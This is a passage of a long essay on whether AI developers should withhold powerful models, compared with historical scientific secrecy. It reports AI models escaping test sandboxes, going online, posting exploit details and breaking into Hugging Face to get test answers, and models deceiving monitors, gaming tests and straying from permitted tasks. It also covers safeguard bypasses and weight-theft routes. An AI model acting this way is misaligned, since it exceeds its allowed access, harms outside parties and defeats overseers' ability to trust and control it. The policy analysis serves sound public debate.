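Most open-weight models were several months behind. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best one in June 2026, GLM-5.2, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short tasks. On long simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. One long attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model. AISI warned that this lag of several months did not predict how soon open-weight models would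 repeat the larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, exactly 100 days after Anthropic's announcement, and published its weights soon afterwards. British and American government testers compared it with the leading closed models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave each model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs website code in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious result was for a model to run its own code on the target, which the leading models did for 20 of the flaws on average and Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop any of its attempts.

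The length of the head start therefore depends on the measure used. A rival's model came close on AISI's tests after about three weeks, but it took just over three months for an open-weight model to complete the simulated network attack even once. The lead over open-weight models was longer still in writing exploits, the ability that worried Anthropic most.

Mozilla was able to start fixing Firefox within three weeks, but that was not enough time for volunteers to work through hundreds of reports. When Fable 5 came out in June, most of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software still had no known patch. Commey's condition for early access is that defenders have protection in place before attackers get a substitute. That condition was met for some large companies, but not for much of the software that they and everyone else use.

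### Could smaller models already do this?

Some security researchers doubted that Mythos Preview was exceptional. In May, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that was just as good, although the user had to supply more "scaffolding", the instructions and software that guide a model through a task. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had also noticed that AI-written security reports had suddenly improved, after being obviously wrong or of low quality until a few months earlier.

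If smaller models can find the same flaws, attackers already had much of the capability, and withholding Mythos Preview protected less than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic partly agreed in May, writing that many generally available models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

But finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that they were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into a complete attack. The Firefox experiment supports their focus on exploits, because Opus 4.6 had found those flaws itself but could hardly ever exploit them. If a cheap model finds the same flaws, that is a good argument against calling Mythos Preview unique at searching code. To show that withholding Mythos Preview was pointless, someone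 would have to get the cheap model to write the exploits too.

The need for scaffolding also affects who benefits. A skilled criminal group can build its own, so it may have gained little from Mythos Preview that it could not get elsewhere. The engineers who woke up to a working exploit had no security training and only had to ask the model for one. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the model extended the Goldilocks zone to people like these engineers, and restricting access probably hindered them most.

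### Models that failed their own tests

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that the company had shelved the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to permitted tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

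The companies that held back GPT-2 and Mythos Preview worried that people would use a working model to do harm. They could reduce that danger by choosing the users, and delay gave others time to prepare. Vetting customers helps much less when a model deceives the people it works for, since an honest customer could suffer as much as anyone. Outsiders also have no patch to install while they wait, so the developer has to change the model or train another one. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was therefore more like a manufacturer holding back a faulty product than physicists hiding a measurement, and it is weak evidence about whether secrecy prevents misuse.

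A single model can raise both concerns. According to The Decoder's account of the Mythos Preview system card, an early version of the model escaped a secured test environment during Anthropic's internal use, gained internet access and posted details of its exploit on public websites. Anthropic reported that the final version misbehaved less often than earlier models, but warned partners not to let it work unsupervised where mistakes would be hard to reverse.

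By November 2026 many employees of both companies thought their unreleased models were too powerful to release safely, according to an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources and summarised in Yeni Şafak's *Models seen as too powerful to release*. Employees worried that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to cheat and get around its restrictions. They also said that the most advanced models were giving human monitors deceptive explanations of their reasoning. Some staff thought the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

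These worries mainly concern the models' own behaviour, so they resemble the case of GPT-6.1 Astra more than the case of GPT-2. The sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot examine the models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold models back even when this was costly, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

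## How does a trained model differ from a dangerous paper?

A dangerous paper describes work that readers would still have to understand and carry out, whereas a trained model can do part of that work itself. A withheld model also goes on running inside the company that developed it. Some differences between models and papers make withholding easier than it was for physicists and biologists, while others make it harder.

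### How much skill the user still needs

A model can already do most of the work of hacking. The Anthropic engineers who woke up to a working exploit that a model had written had no security training. Biology is harder for a model because someone has to handle the cells and liquids, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how much a model helps.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult problems to solve at a computer. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with language models also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had plenty of time, so the comparison probably favors the novices.

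*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested hands-on skill. For eight weeks in 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them written procedures. Half could use leading models with the safety filters turned off, and the other half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with model access finished the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

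People with models did get further through most of the steps. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

AISI is more worried. Its studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model's help, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now beat experts with doctorates at working out why an experiment failed. These findings don't necessarily contradict the trial, because some novices can succeed with a model even if nearly as many would have succeeded with the internet alone. Models have also improved since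 the summer of 2025.

Secrecy is more useful when the secret takes less skill to use, but it is no easier to maintain. Withholding a hacking model stops many people who couldn't have used a technical paper, and a leak does correspondingly more damage. The trial suggests that this effect was still small in laboratory biology in 2025.

### How one theft can end the secret

Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of a bomb, and the Soviets then needed four years to build one. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished product and, with enough chips, could start using it almost at once, without the AI company's safeguards. RAND calls the weights the company's "crown jewels" because they contain the results of its spending on data, methods and computing power.

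Copying a trained model's weights costs almost nothing. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which anyone may download, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. They would fit on a portable drive, and sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three hours.

In one respect, though, weights are easier to guard than a scientific result, because they are so large. Anybody at Columbia could have memorised Fermi's graphite measurement, which was a single number, but nobody can memorise the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights. A company can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, copying Kimi K3 would take 16 days, which gives the company time to notice.

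RAND (2024) identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from deceiving an employee to a military takeover. It estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software a model runs on, while the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance. It advised companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, let fewer people access them, and look out for disloyal employees. It also defined five levels of security, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

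The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level three (Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Their defences may stop criminals but not the best government hackers. Anthropic had admitted this in August and said that no leading developer had reached the level required, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The *Financial Times* report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*.

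The same two companies are guarding the encryption weaknesses they announced that week. A state that broke in could steal the written findings or a model that might be able to find the weaknesses again.

Better security is slow and expensive. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is a draft standard for level five, which aims to withstand the most capable states even when the theft is one of their top priorities. But secure data centres take years to build, while models improve in months (Arnold, *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, 2025). Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work.

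The methods for building a model are harder to protect than its weights. They are scattered across code, documents and people's memories, and an engineer can reveal some of them in a short conversation, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). But losing the weights, though less likely, is much worse, because a competitor who learns only a method still has to pay to train a model with it.

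### Selling the answers and keeping the model

AI companies have made withholding easier by selling access to their models while keeping the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts, whereas a journal cannot see what readers do with a paper or take it back from those who misuse it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had caught one criminal using Claude to steal data and extort money, and another using it to write ransomware for sale.

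This control is far from complete, however. AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. Competitors can also use any answer a company sells to help train their own models through distillation.

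Withholding a model also deprives the public of more than withholding a paper does. Only specialists would have lost anything if the methods section of Fouchier's bird flu paper had been withheld. An AI model may help one person translate a letter and another repair a hospital's software, and both lose that help if the developer withholds the model. The developer can reduce this loss by blocking only dangerous subjects, but defenders often need the same help as attackers and would lose it too.

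In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face's staff first tried to fight the intruder with an American company's model, but the model's safeguards against hacking got in their way. They switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders a less restricted model. Vetting can stop safeguards from obstructing defenders, but only for organisations that have been vetted before an attack starts.

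### Abilities that nobody has found yet

The words of a published paper stay the same, although readers may find new uses for them. People can get more out of a model without changing its weights if they think of better instructions or tools, so a test shows only what the model did with the ones that were tried.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using models, so the novices were leaving some of the models' ability unused. With practice, people like them could become more dangerous even if no new model is released.

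OpenAI had a similar experience with a model it had trained to work on tasks for long periods. When a limited number of staff used the model, they saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

Even specialists struggle to predict what the next model will be able to do. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Task length would almost triple in a year at the first rate and grow nearly sixfold at the second. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

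This makes it harder to decide what to withhold. Nobody can recall published weights, so a company has to make the right decision before releasing them, accounting for every tool that anyone will later connect to the model. AISI calls the hacking skills of open-weight models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

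### When another model can find the secret

Outsiders who wanted the botulinum sequence withheld in 2013 needed the bacteria. If a model produced a finding, however, someone with a similar model may be able to reproduce it without stealing anything.

The chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts, as it does with the number of laboratories in the unilateralist's curse. If a model makes a particular discovery once in a thousand attempts, a thousand independent attempts give a 63% chance of success and five thousand give more than 99%. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000. At that rate, five thousand would cost just under $100,000, which many governments and criminal groups could afford.

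The calculation assumes that the model can make the discovery at all, and that somebody can recognise a success among thousands of failures. Success is easy to recognise when the result is a working exploit or a proof that a computer can check. The searcher also has to know what to look for, and an announcement that somebody has found a weakness provides part of that knowledge.

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to recognise the problem. They are restricting access to their findings and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. The safeguards apply to both the models they sell and the ones their staff use.

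These safeguards do not restrict anyone else's models. In their joint statement, the companies repeat Goldwasser's point that slowing research will not stop adversaries (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026)). They also point out that American laboratories are not the only ones, according to Dnews' *OpenAI και Anthropic προειδοποιούν*.

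Nobody has published a figure for how far open-weight models lag in breaking encryption. The lag may be longer than the four to seven months that AISI found for hacking, because the models that found the weaknesses were unreleased. But even if it is twice that, people could download a model capable of repeating the work before the end of 2028, well ahead of the American and British deadlines for replacing encryption.

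A model's discovery is much harder to keep secret because other laboratories can rediscover it with their own models. The physicists of 1940 had to persuade a few dozen colleagues to stay quiet. A developer would need every other laboratory with a good enough model to restrict that model too, or the discovery would not stay secret for long.

### Keeping knowledge out of the model

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. With most safeguards, the developer trains a finished model to refuse certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can usually recover it with a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer.

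O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed knowledge about dangerous biology from the training data before training began. They listed technical terms common in texts on the subject, and their strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the main training set. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

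To avoid handling real weapons information, the researchers tested the models with harmless questions on related biology. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered one. When the models had to judge each answer choice separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss in other subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo their own work by training the filtered models on the missing biology. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. This is encouraging, but the whole attack took only 17 hours on two chips, and a determined group could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to find than the chips. The biology texts and two companion sets, with their test questions, had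 cost more than $200,000 to put together.

The filter also failed when someone pasted a relevant passage into the question, because the filtered models could use it as well as any other model. A second safeguard blocked this, but no combination of safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood both a pasted passage and further training. Their models were also too weak to work out the missing facts by reasoning, which a leading model might be able to do.

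The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, used the same approach for Evo 2, an open-weight model that it trained on DNA sequences and released in 2025. The institute left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, animals and plants, out of the training data, so the model handled them poorly. But later that year, James Black and colleagues reported that they had restored some of the model's ability to handle these viruses by training it further on ones that infect people. The sequences of many such viruses are public, so an attacker would not need to pay experts to prepare the training data.

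Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. It removed hacking material from both the training text and the practice exercises. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The Next Web reported that the previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement over that model.

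The effect was probably so small because Moonshot deliberately kept the model's general programming skills, and Mythos Preview's hacking ability had also come from general skills. Filtering seems to work best for specific facts that appear in relatively few documents, and much less well for a skill that a model can assemble from other skills.

Still, filtering lets developers release a model's weights without some of the knowledge they would otherwise contain, much like printing a paper without its most dangerous page. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies selling access to a filtered model could also store the sensitive facts in a separate database and let the model retrieve them only for trusted customers.

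### Harm from a model that nobody has released

Szilard's reactor calculations did no harm while they sat in a journal's files. But when a company withholds a model, its employees are usually still training it, testing it or using it to write code.

The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 turned out to be a combination of OpenAI's models, including one the company had not released. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safeguards turned off and supposedly no internet access. According to Kahn and Forlini, the models got online and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Withholding one model from the public and trying to keep it offline had not protected an outside company.

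The next month, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It said it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It also began to monitor much more of its internal work, and estimated that this would increase the computing power needed for the monitored work by roughly 20%. Sam Altman said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

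By November OpenAI was training its most advanced models without live internet access. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI is therefore treating internal use as a kind of release, which makes sense because employees give a model real work and access to real systems.

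A developer that withholds a model therefore has to contain it as well as keep it secret. If the developer keeps using the model for months, withholding it may even prolong the danger to everyone whose computers it could reach.

### Computing power and plutonium

The difficulty of obtaining plutonium did more than secrecy to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and some people hope that the need for computing power will limit the spread of AI in the same way. Training a leading model takes a huge number of advanced chips. As with plutonium, few producers can make them. Governments can also count the chips, restrict their export and see the data centres that house them.

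Chips are still easier to hide than a plutonium plant. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips despite American export controls, The Decoder reports. The greater difficulty is that a given task needs less and less computing power. By contrast, better designs have only slowly reduced the amount of plutonium in a bomb since 1945, and none has eliminated it.

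The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a score that costs $1 million to reach today would cost about $77,000 after a year, $5,900 after two and $460 after three. Some costs have fallen faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a doctoral-level science test cost a model's user about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question.

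These figures are for using a model, not training one. Training the most capable models is still so expensive that only a few organisations can do it, and chip controls can probably keep it that way for some time. But anyone who steals or downloads the weights avoids that cost. Just holding Kimi K3's weights in memory takes about ten Nvidia H200 chips, which is too many for most amateurs, but plenty of companies and universities have more.

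Chip controls can therefore delay a country or company that wants to train its own leading model, but they do little to stop people from using last year's best model once its weights are public. A government that relied on controlling chips as it once relied on controlling plutonium would have to track smaller and smaller quantities of chips, until it was tracking ordinary office equipment.

### Are these only differences of degree?

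A sceptic can reply that none of this is really new. People have long been able to copy software for free, and to launch attacks with programs they do not understand. Anyone can download the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus, and companies will turn many sequences into DNA. Something withheld has also caused harm before. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that probably came from a laboratory in the building where she worked.

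| Feature of a model | An older case that shared it | What a model adds |
|---|---|---|
| It does part of the work | Ready-made attack programs | It can adapt the attack to a new target |
| Copies are almost free | All software; virus sequences | One file contains many different abilities |
| A company can sell its use | Software that runs on the seller's servers | The seller can check each request for danger |
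| It has many purposes | Encryption | Far more of them, including unrelated ones |
| Its abilities are partly unknown | A newly altered virus | Better tools can increase them after release |
| Others can rediscover its findings | Rival laboratories | Anyone who can run a model can buy thousands of attempts |
| Its maker can leave knowledge out | A redacted paper | It may work out what is missing |
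| It can do harm while withheld | A virus in a laboratory | It can exploit flaws in whatever contains it |

The reply is right about copying, which also defeated American export controls on encryption. It is also fairly strong in biology, where Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that the need for practical skill still protected people in 2025, as it did when the bird flu papers came out.

But a difference of degree can be large enough to reverse a decision to publish. A patch that makes it safe to publish a software flaw may no longer be enough if a model lets ten times as many people exploit the flaw.

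A trained model might rediscover a withheld finding, and this is the difference the sceptic will find hardest to explain away. Rival scientists have always repeated one another's work, but they had to spend years learning how, and an old attack program never helped anyone discover a different secret. Somebody who stole the botulinum sequence in 2013 would have had only that sequence. With the models that found the encryption weaknesses, a thief might be able to find those weaknesses again and then look for others that OpenAI and Anthropic have not found.

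## What does secrecy cost, and who checks the people who keep it?

During the Second World War the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, and at the end of the war it lifted almost all the remaining orders on one day. The economist Daniel Gross used these orders to measure some of the costs of secrecy. The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of print, but they also kept products off the market and led to fewer later inventions.

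Gross could study the inventions because the secrets eventually came out. While a secret lasts, outsiders have to trust the people keeping it, who may have unstated reasons for silence. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI announced a proof in mathematical physics but showed the 1,147-page explanation only to a small outside committee, although its stated reasons had nothing to do with danger.

### Eleven thousand secret patents

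A patent examiner who saw an application that might matter to national defence passed it to reviewers from four wartime agencies. If any one of them recommended secrecy, the patent office stopped examining the application and ordered the inventor not to disclose it. The inventor could not appeal the order and faced up to two years in prison for violating it. About one application in 25 received an order. At the height of the war, more than half of applications in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber received one.

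Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, compared firms that had patented before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order. The larger the share of a firm's wartime applications that became secret, the less likely the firm was to patent in the same field afterwards, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. It came mainly from small firms and from firms without government research contracts. Some of these firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks they more likely changed their research, because large firms reacted less even though they would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets.

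The effect on other inventors was harder to measure because the reviewers had chosen important inventions to keep secret. Later patents cited the secret ones more than 1.5 times as often as typical patents from the same field and year, so a simple comparison would make secrecy appear to help innovation. Gross therefore compared secret patents with one another. Most of the orders ended in late 1945, so inventions from 1940 had usually been secret for much longer than those from 1945. In a 2019 version of the study, secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019). Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing.

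To study commercial use, Gross searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. The catalogues contained about 10% of the terms from patents that reviewers had never considered for secrecy. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. The search covered only one company, and other firms may have sold products that served the same purpose.

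The inventions seem to have stayed secret, since new terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in the wider literature until the war was over. NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019) concludes that the policy kept inventions out of enemy hands, but this test can't show that, because spies would not have published what they stole.

Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents, so the results measure the harm from keeping radar parts and synthetic materials secret, and are weak evidence about keeping a bomb secret. They also don't show whether the policy was a mistake, since nobody knows what Germany or Japan would have done with the inventions. They do show that the harm fell on small firms without military contracts, which could lose their market and had no say, while firms with contracts could still sell to the government.

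### Does secrecy become more expensive with time?

Gross measured the harm to inventors. In *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz (1989) was more concerned with what secrecy does to the institutions that practise it. He defined openness as public access to the information needed to make public decisions. He accepted that openness also helps adversaries, but thought an open society gains more from it than its enemies do.

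He argues that a secret project cuts itself off from most of the people who could notice its mistakes, and that an insider who does notice one cannot ask outside experts for support. Whoever has more influence therefore tends to win technical disputes. Secrecy also hides waste and favouritism, so officials have less reason to avoid them. People take these habits to the next secret project, and the institution slowly gets worse at its job.

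Kantrowitz thought secrecy could still work well for a short time. When an open society starts keeping secrets in an emergency, its scientists keep the habits they learned from working openly, and fear of the enemy discourages them from abusing secrecy for their own advancement. This would explain why the Manhattan Project succeeded. It would also make secrecy tempting to prolong, because the early gains are much easier to see than the gradual decay.

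The withheld botulinum sequence supports Kantrowitz's claim about mistakes, because secrecy made it harder for other scientists to discover that existing antitoxins worked. The evidence that secrecy causes steady decay is much weaker. Kantrowitz offers few examples, and some old secret institutions have done very well. The NSA, for example, was still ahead of IBM on differential cryptanalysis after more than twenty years of secret work. Private companies also develop products in secret without decaying, though their customers eventually find out whether the products work.

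How long anyone should keep a secret depends partly on whether the harm from secrecy grows over time. If the harm is the same every year, a government can reasonably continue for as long as the benefit is larger, but if the harm keeps growing, even very useful secrecy should end at some point. It's difficult to find out which is true, because a secret agency can hide its failures and often cannot publicize its successes.

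Openness can also be dangerous between rival states. *The Limits of Transparency* (Aftergood, 2006) discusses a book by Kristin Lord, who argues that information about a country's military capabilities can reveal its weakness and encourage a stronger country to attack. Some disputes come from real conflicts of interest, and better information won't resolve them.

### OpenAI's withheld Yang–Mills proof

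Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces, and its predictions are extremely accurate. Mathematicians have never been sure that the theory is logically sound. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is to prove that it exists, meaning that it obeys precise mathematical rules, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved existence. According to the announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (Woit, 2026), the model wrote the proof on 9 September. OpenAI waited until 16 October for a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It then gave the material to five outside physicists and let them decide when to release it. The physicists first wanted to "be convinced that it is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s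 approach to mathematics does not add up*.

Mathematicians objected that OpenAI had published the claim but not the means of checking it. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel of nine mathematicians, asked for immediate release. In a statement quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, the panel said there was "no scientific reason" for further delay, since OpenAI had said the Lean version was finished.

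This complaint still mattered after a computer check, because Lean confirms only that a conclusion follows from its premises. People still have to confirm that the conclusion means what the company says it means. Earlier that month, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge had found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, perhaps by a different route. His team could find the mismatch because both versions were public.

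On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they still held back the written proof, which they did not claim to understand fully, and gave no reason for doing so. Within hours other groups were using AI to turn the code into their own explanations.

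The committee released the 1,147 pages later in November, after about a month of secrecy. According to Woit (2026), in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, it acknowledged the controversy but defended the delay, saying it had a responsibility to check an important, unsolicited claim before distributing it. That would be a good reason if OpenAI had also waited, but newspapers were already reporting the claim, so the delay mostly held up the claim's critics.

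Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, is the harshest of them. He argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only "weak existence", which the official description of the prize problem doesn't accept unless the author also proves other properties of the theory. Roughly, this kind of proof shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but not that the limit behaves as Yang–Mills theory should. The committee thinks the proof meets the existence requirement. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description, calls the proof a "very important milestone".

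The theorem is therefore proved, but people disagree about whether it is the one the prize asks for. The mass gap is still open. OpenAI also announced a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles and forces. Woit points out that the released material contains no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. The committee is still far from finishing its assessments of this part, but other physicists can now check it too.

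### Safety or self-interest?

Secrecy meant to protect the public can also protect the person keeping the secret, which is why Crootof worried about pretexts. In October 2024, the US standards agency NIST and the company Humane Intelligence ran an exercise at a conference in Virginia in which about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For instance, Meta's Llama model gave instructions for joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian or Gujarati.

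*Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the government never published a study that found 139 ways to defeat AI safeguards. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the reason was to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, though officials could have argued that the methods were too dangerous to print. A former NIST employee said such studies had been very difficult to release under President Biden too. NIST declined to comment, so the public has only these accounts, most of them anonymous. The study also found parts of NIST's own testing guidelines too vague to be useful, which would have helped other testers to know.

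OpenAI faced a similar accusation about its economic research. At least two members of the research team reportedly resigned in 2025 because the company was reluctant to publish findings about lost jobs and other harms. One of them, Tom Cunningham, thought the team was turning into a propaganda arm. According to KultureGeek's *OpenAI accusé d'autocensure*, the company's strategy chief replied that OpenAI was more than a research laboratory and had to take responsibility for AI's effects. A company can reasonably prefer to work on solutions, but it can't justify withholding a study of unemployment on the grounds that the findings would help someone build a weapon.

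Outsiders can learn something about a company's motives from whether it publishes the harmless parts of a secret. Suppose they think a company is equally likely to be hiding a test report for safety or to avoid embarrassment. If a safety-minded company would publish a summary 80% of the time, and an embarrassed one 20% of the time, a missing summary reduces the chance that safety is the reason from 50% to 20%. These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning. By the same reasoning, a secret training method is poor evidence of motive, because a cautious company and a greedy one would both hide it.

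Other evidence includes whether the company also withholds flattering results, accepts a loss to keep the secret, and publishes once the danger has passed. Reviewers who have seen the material can also help, particularly if the company did not choose them. By most of these tests, the Yang–Mills delay looks like self-interest or poor judgement, since OpenAI publicised the flattering part at once. The encryption findings look more like protection, partly because the companies took them to the government.

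### Who should have the most capable models?

Advocates of open-weight models think closed access is dangerous even when the people in charge mean well. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in 2023 that if AI becomes extremely powerful, the few people with full access to the best models will have power over everyone else, who can use only what the owners choose to sell them. He added that governments and ambitious individuals will want to take over whatever the owners control, so restricting access for safety could lead to the tyranny it was meant to prevent. Howard preferred to trust society as a whole, because he thought most people would use AI to protect one another.

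Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in 2024 that open models would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He acknowledged a commercial interest, since Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it released.

At a meeting at the Royal Society in London in October 2026, Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, asked why AI companies should decide who gets to use their best models. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, a research board advised by scientific committees decides who gets to use the facilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised $5 million to a fund that gives some researchers access to the models, but the mathematician Ana Caraiani pointed out that no institution in her native Romania can apply. Infobae's *Matemáticos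 temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026) also reports that Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, does not consider open-weight models a substitute, because they are not as good.

Unequal access can also make scientists more secretive. In *Getting Access*, Woit reports hearing that some physicists at a workshop wanted panels without anyone from the AI companies, because they feared the companies would take their ideas and develop them with better models.

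The usual reply is that some abilities are too dangerous for everyone to have. Bridson accepts this for a technique that could break the encryption protecting online commerce, though he objects strongly to private ownership of fundamental knowledge. Howard's trust in the majority works where defenders can use a model to undo what attackers do with it, but it works badly in biology, where one person could start an outbreak that thousands of careful people could not stop. Open weights also spread power less evenly than their advocates suggest, because running the models still requires paying for chips.

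Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different things. The danger of a particular ability justifies restricting that ability, but it doesn't justify letting the company that built the model decide alone who may use the model for number theory. Giving the decision to a single government agency doesn't solve the problem either, because the agency may have its own interest in the outcome, as the NSA did when it reportedly asked for a pause in cryptography research.

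### Outside panels

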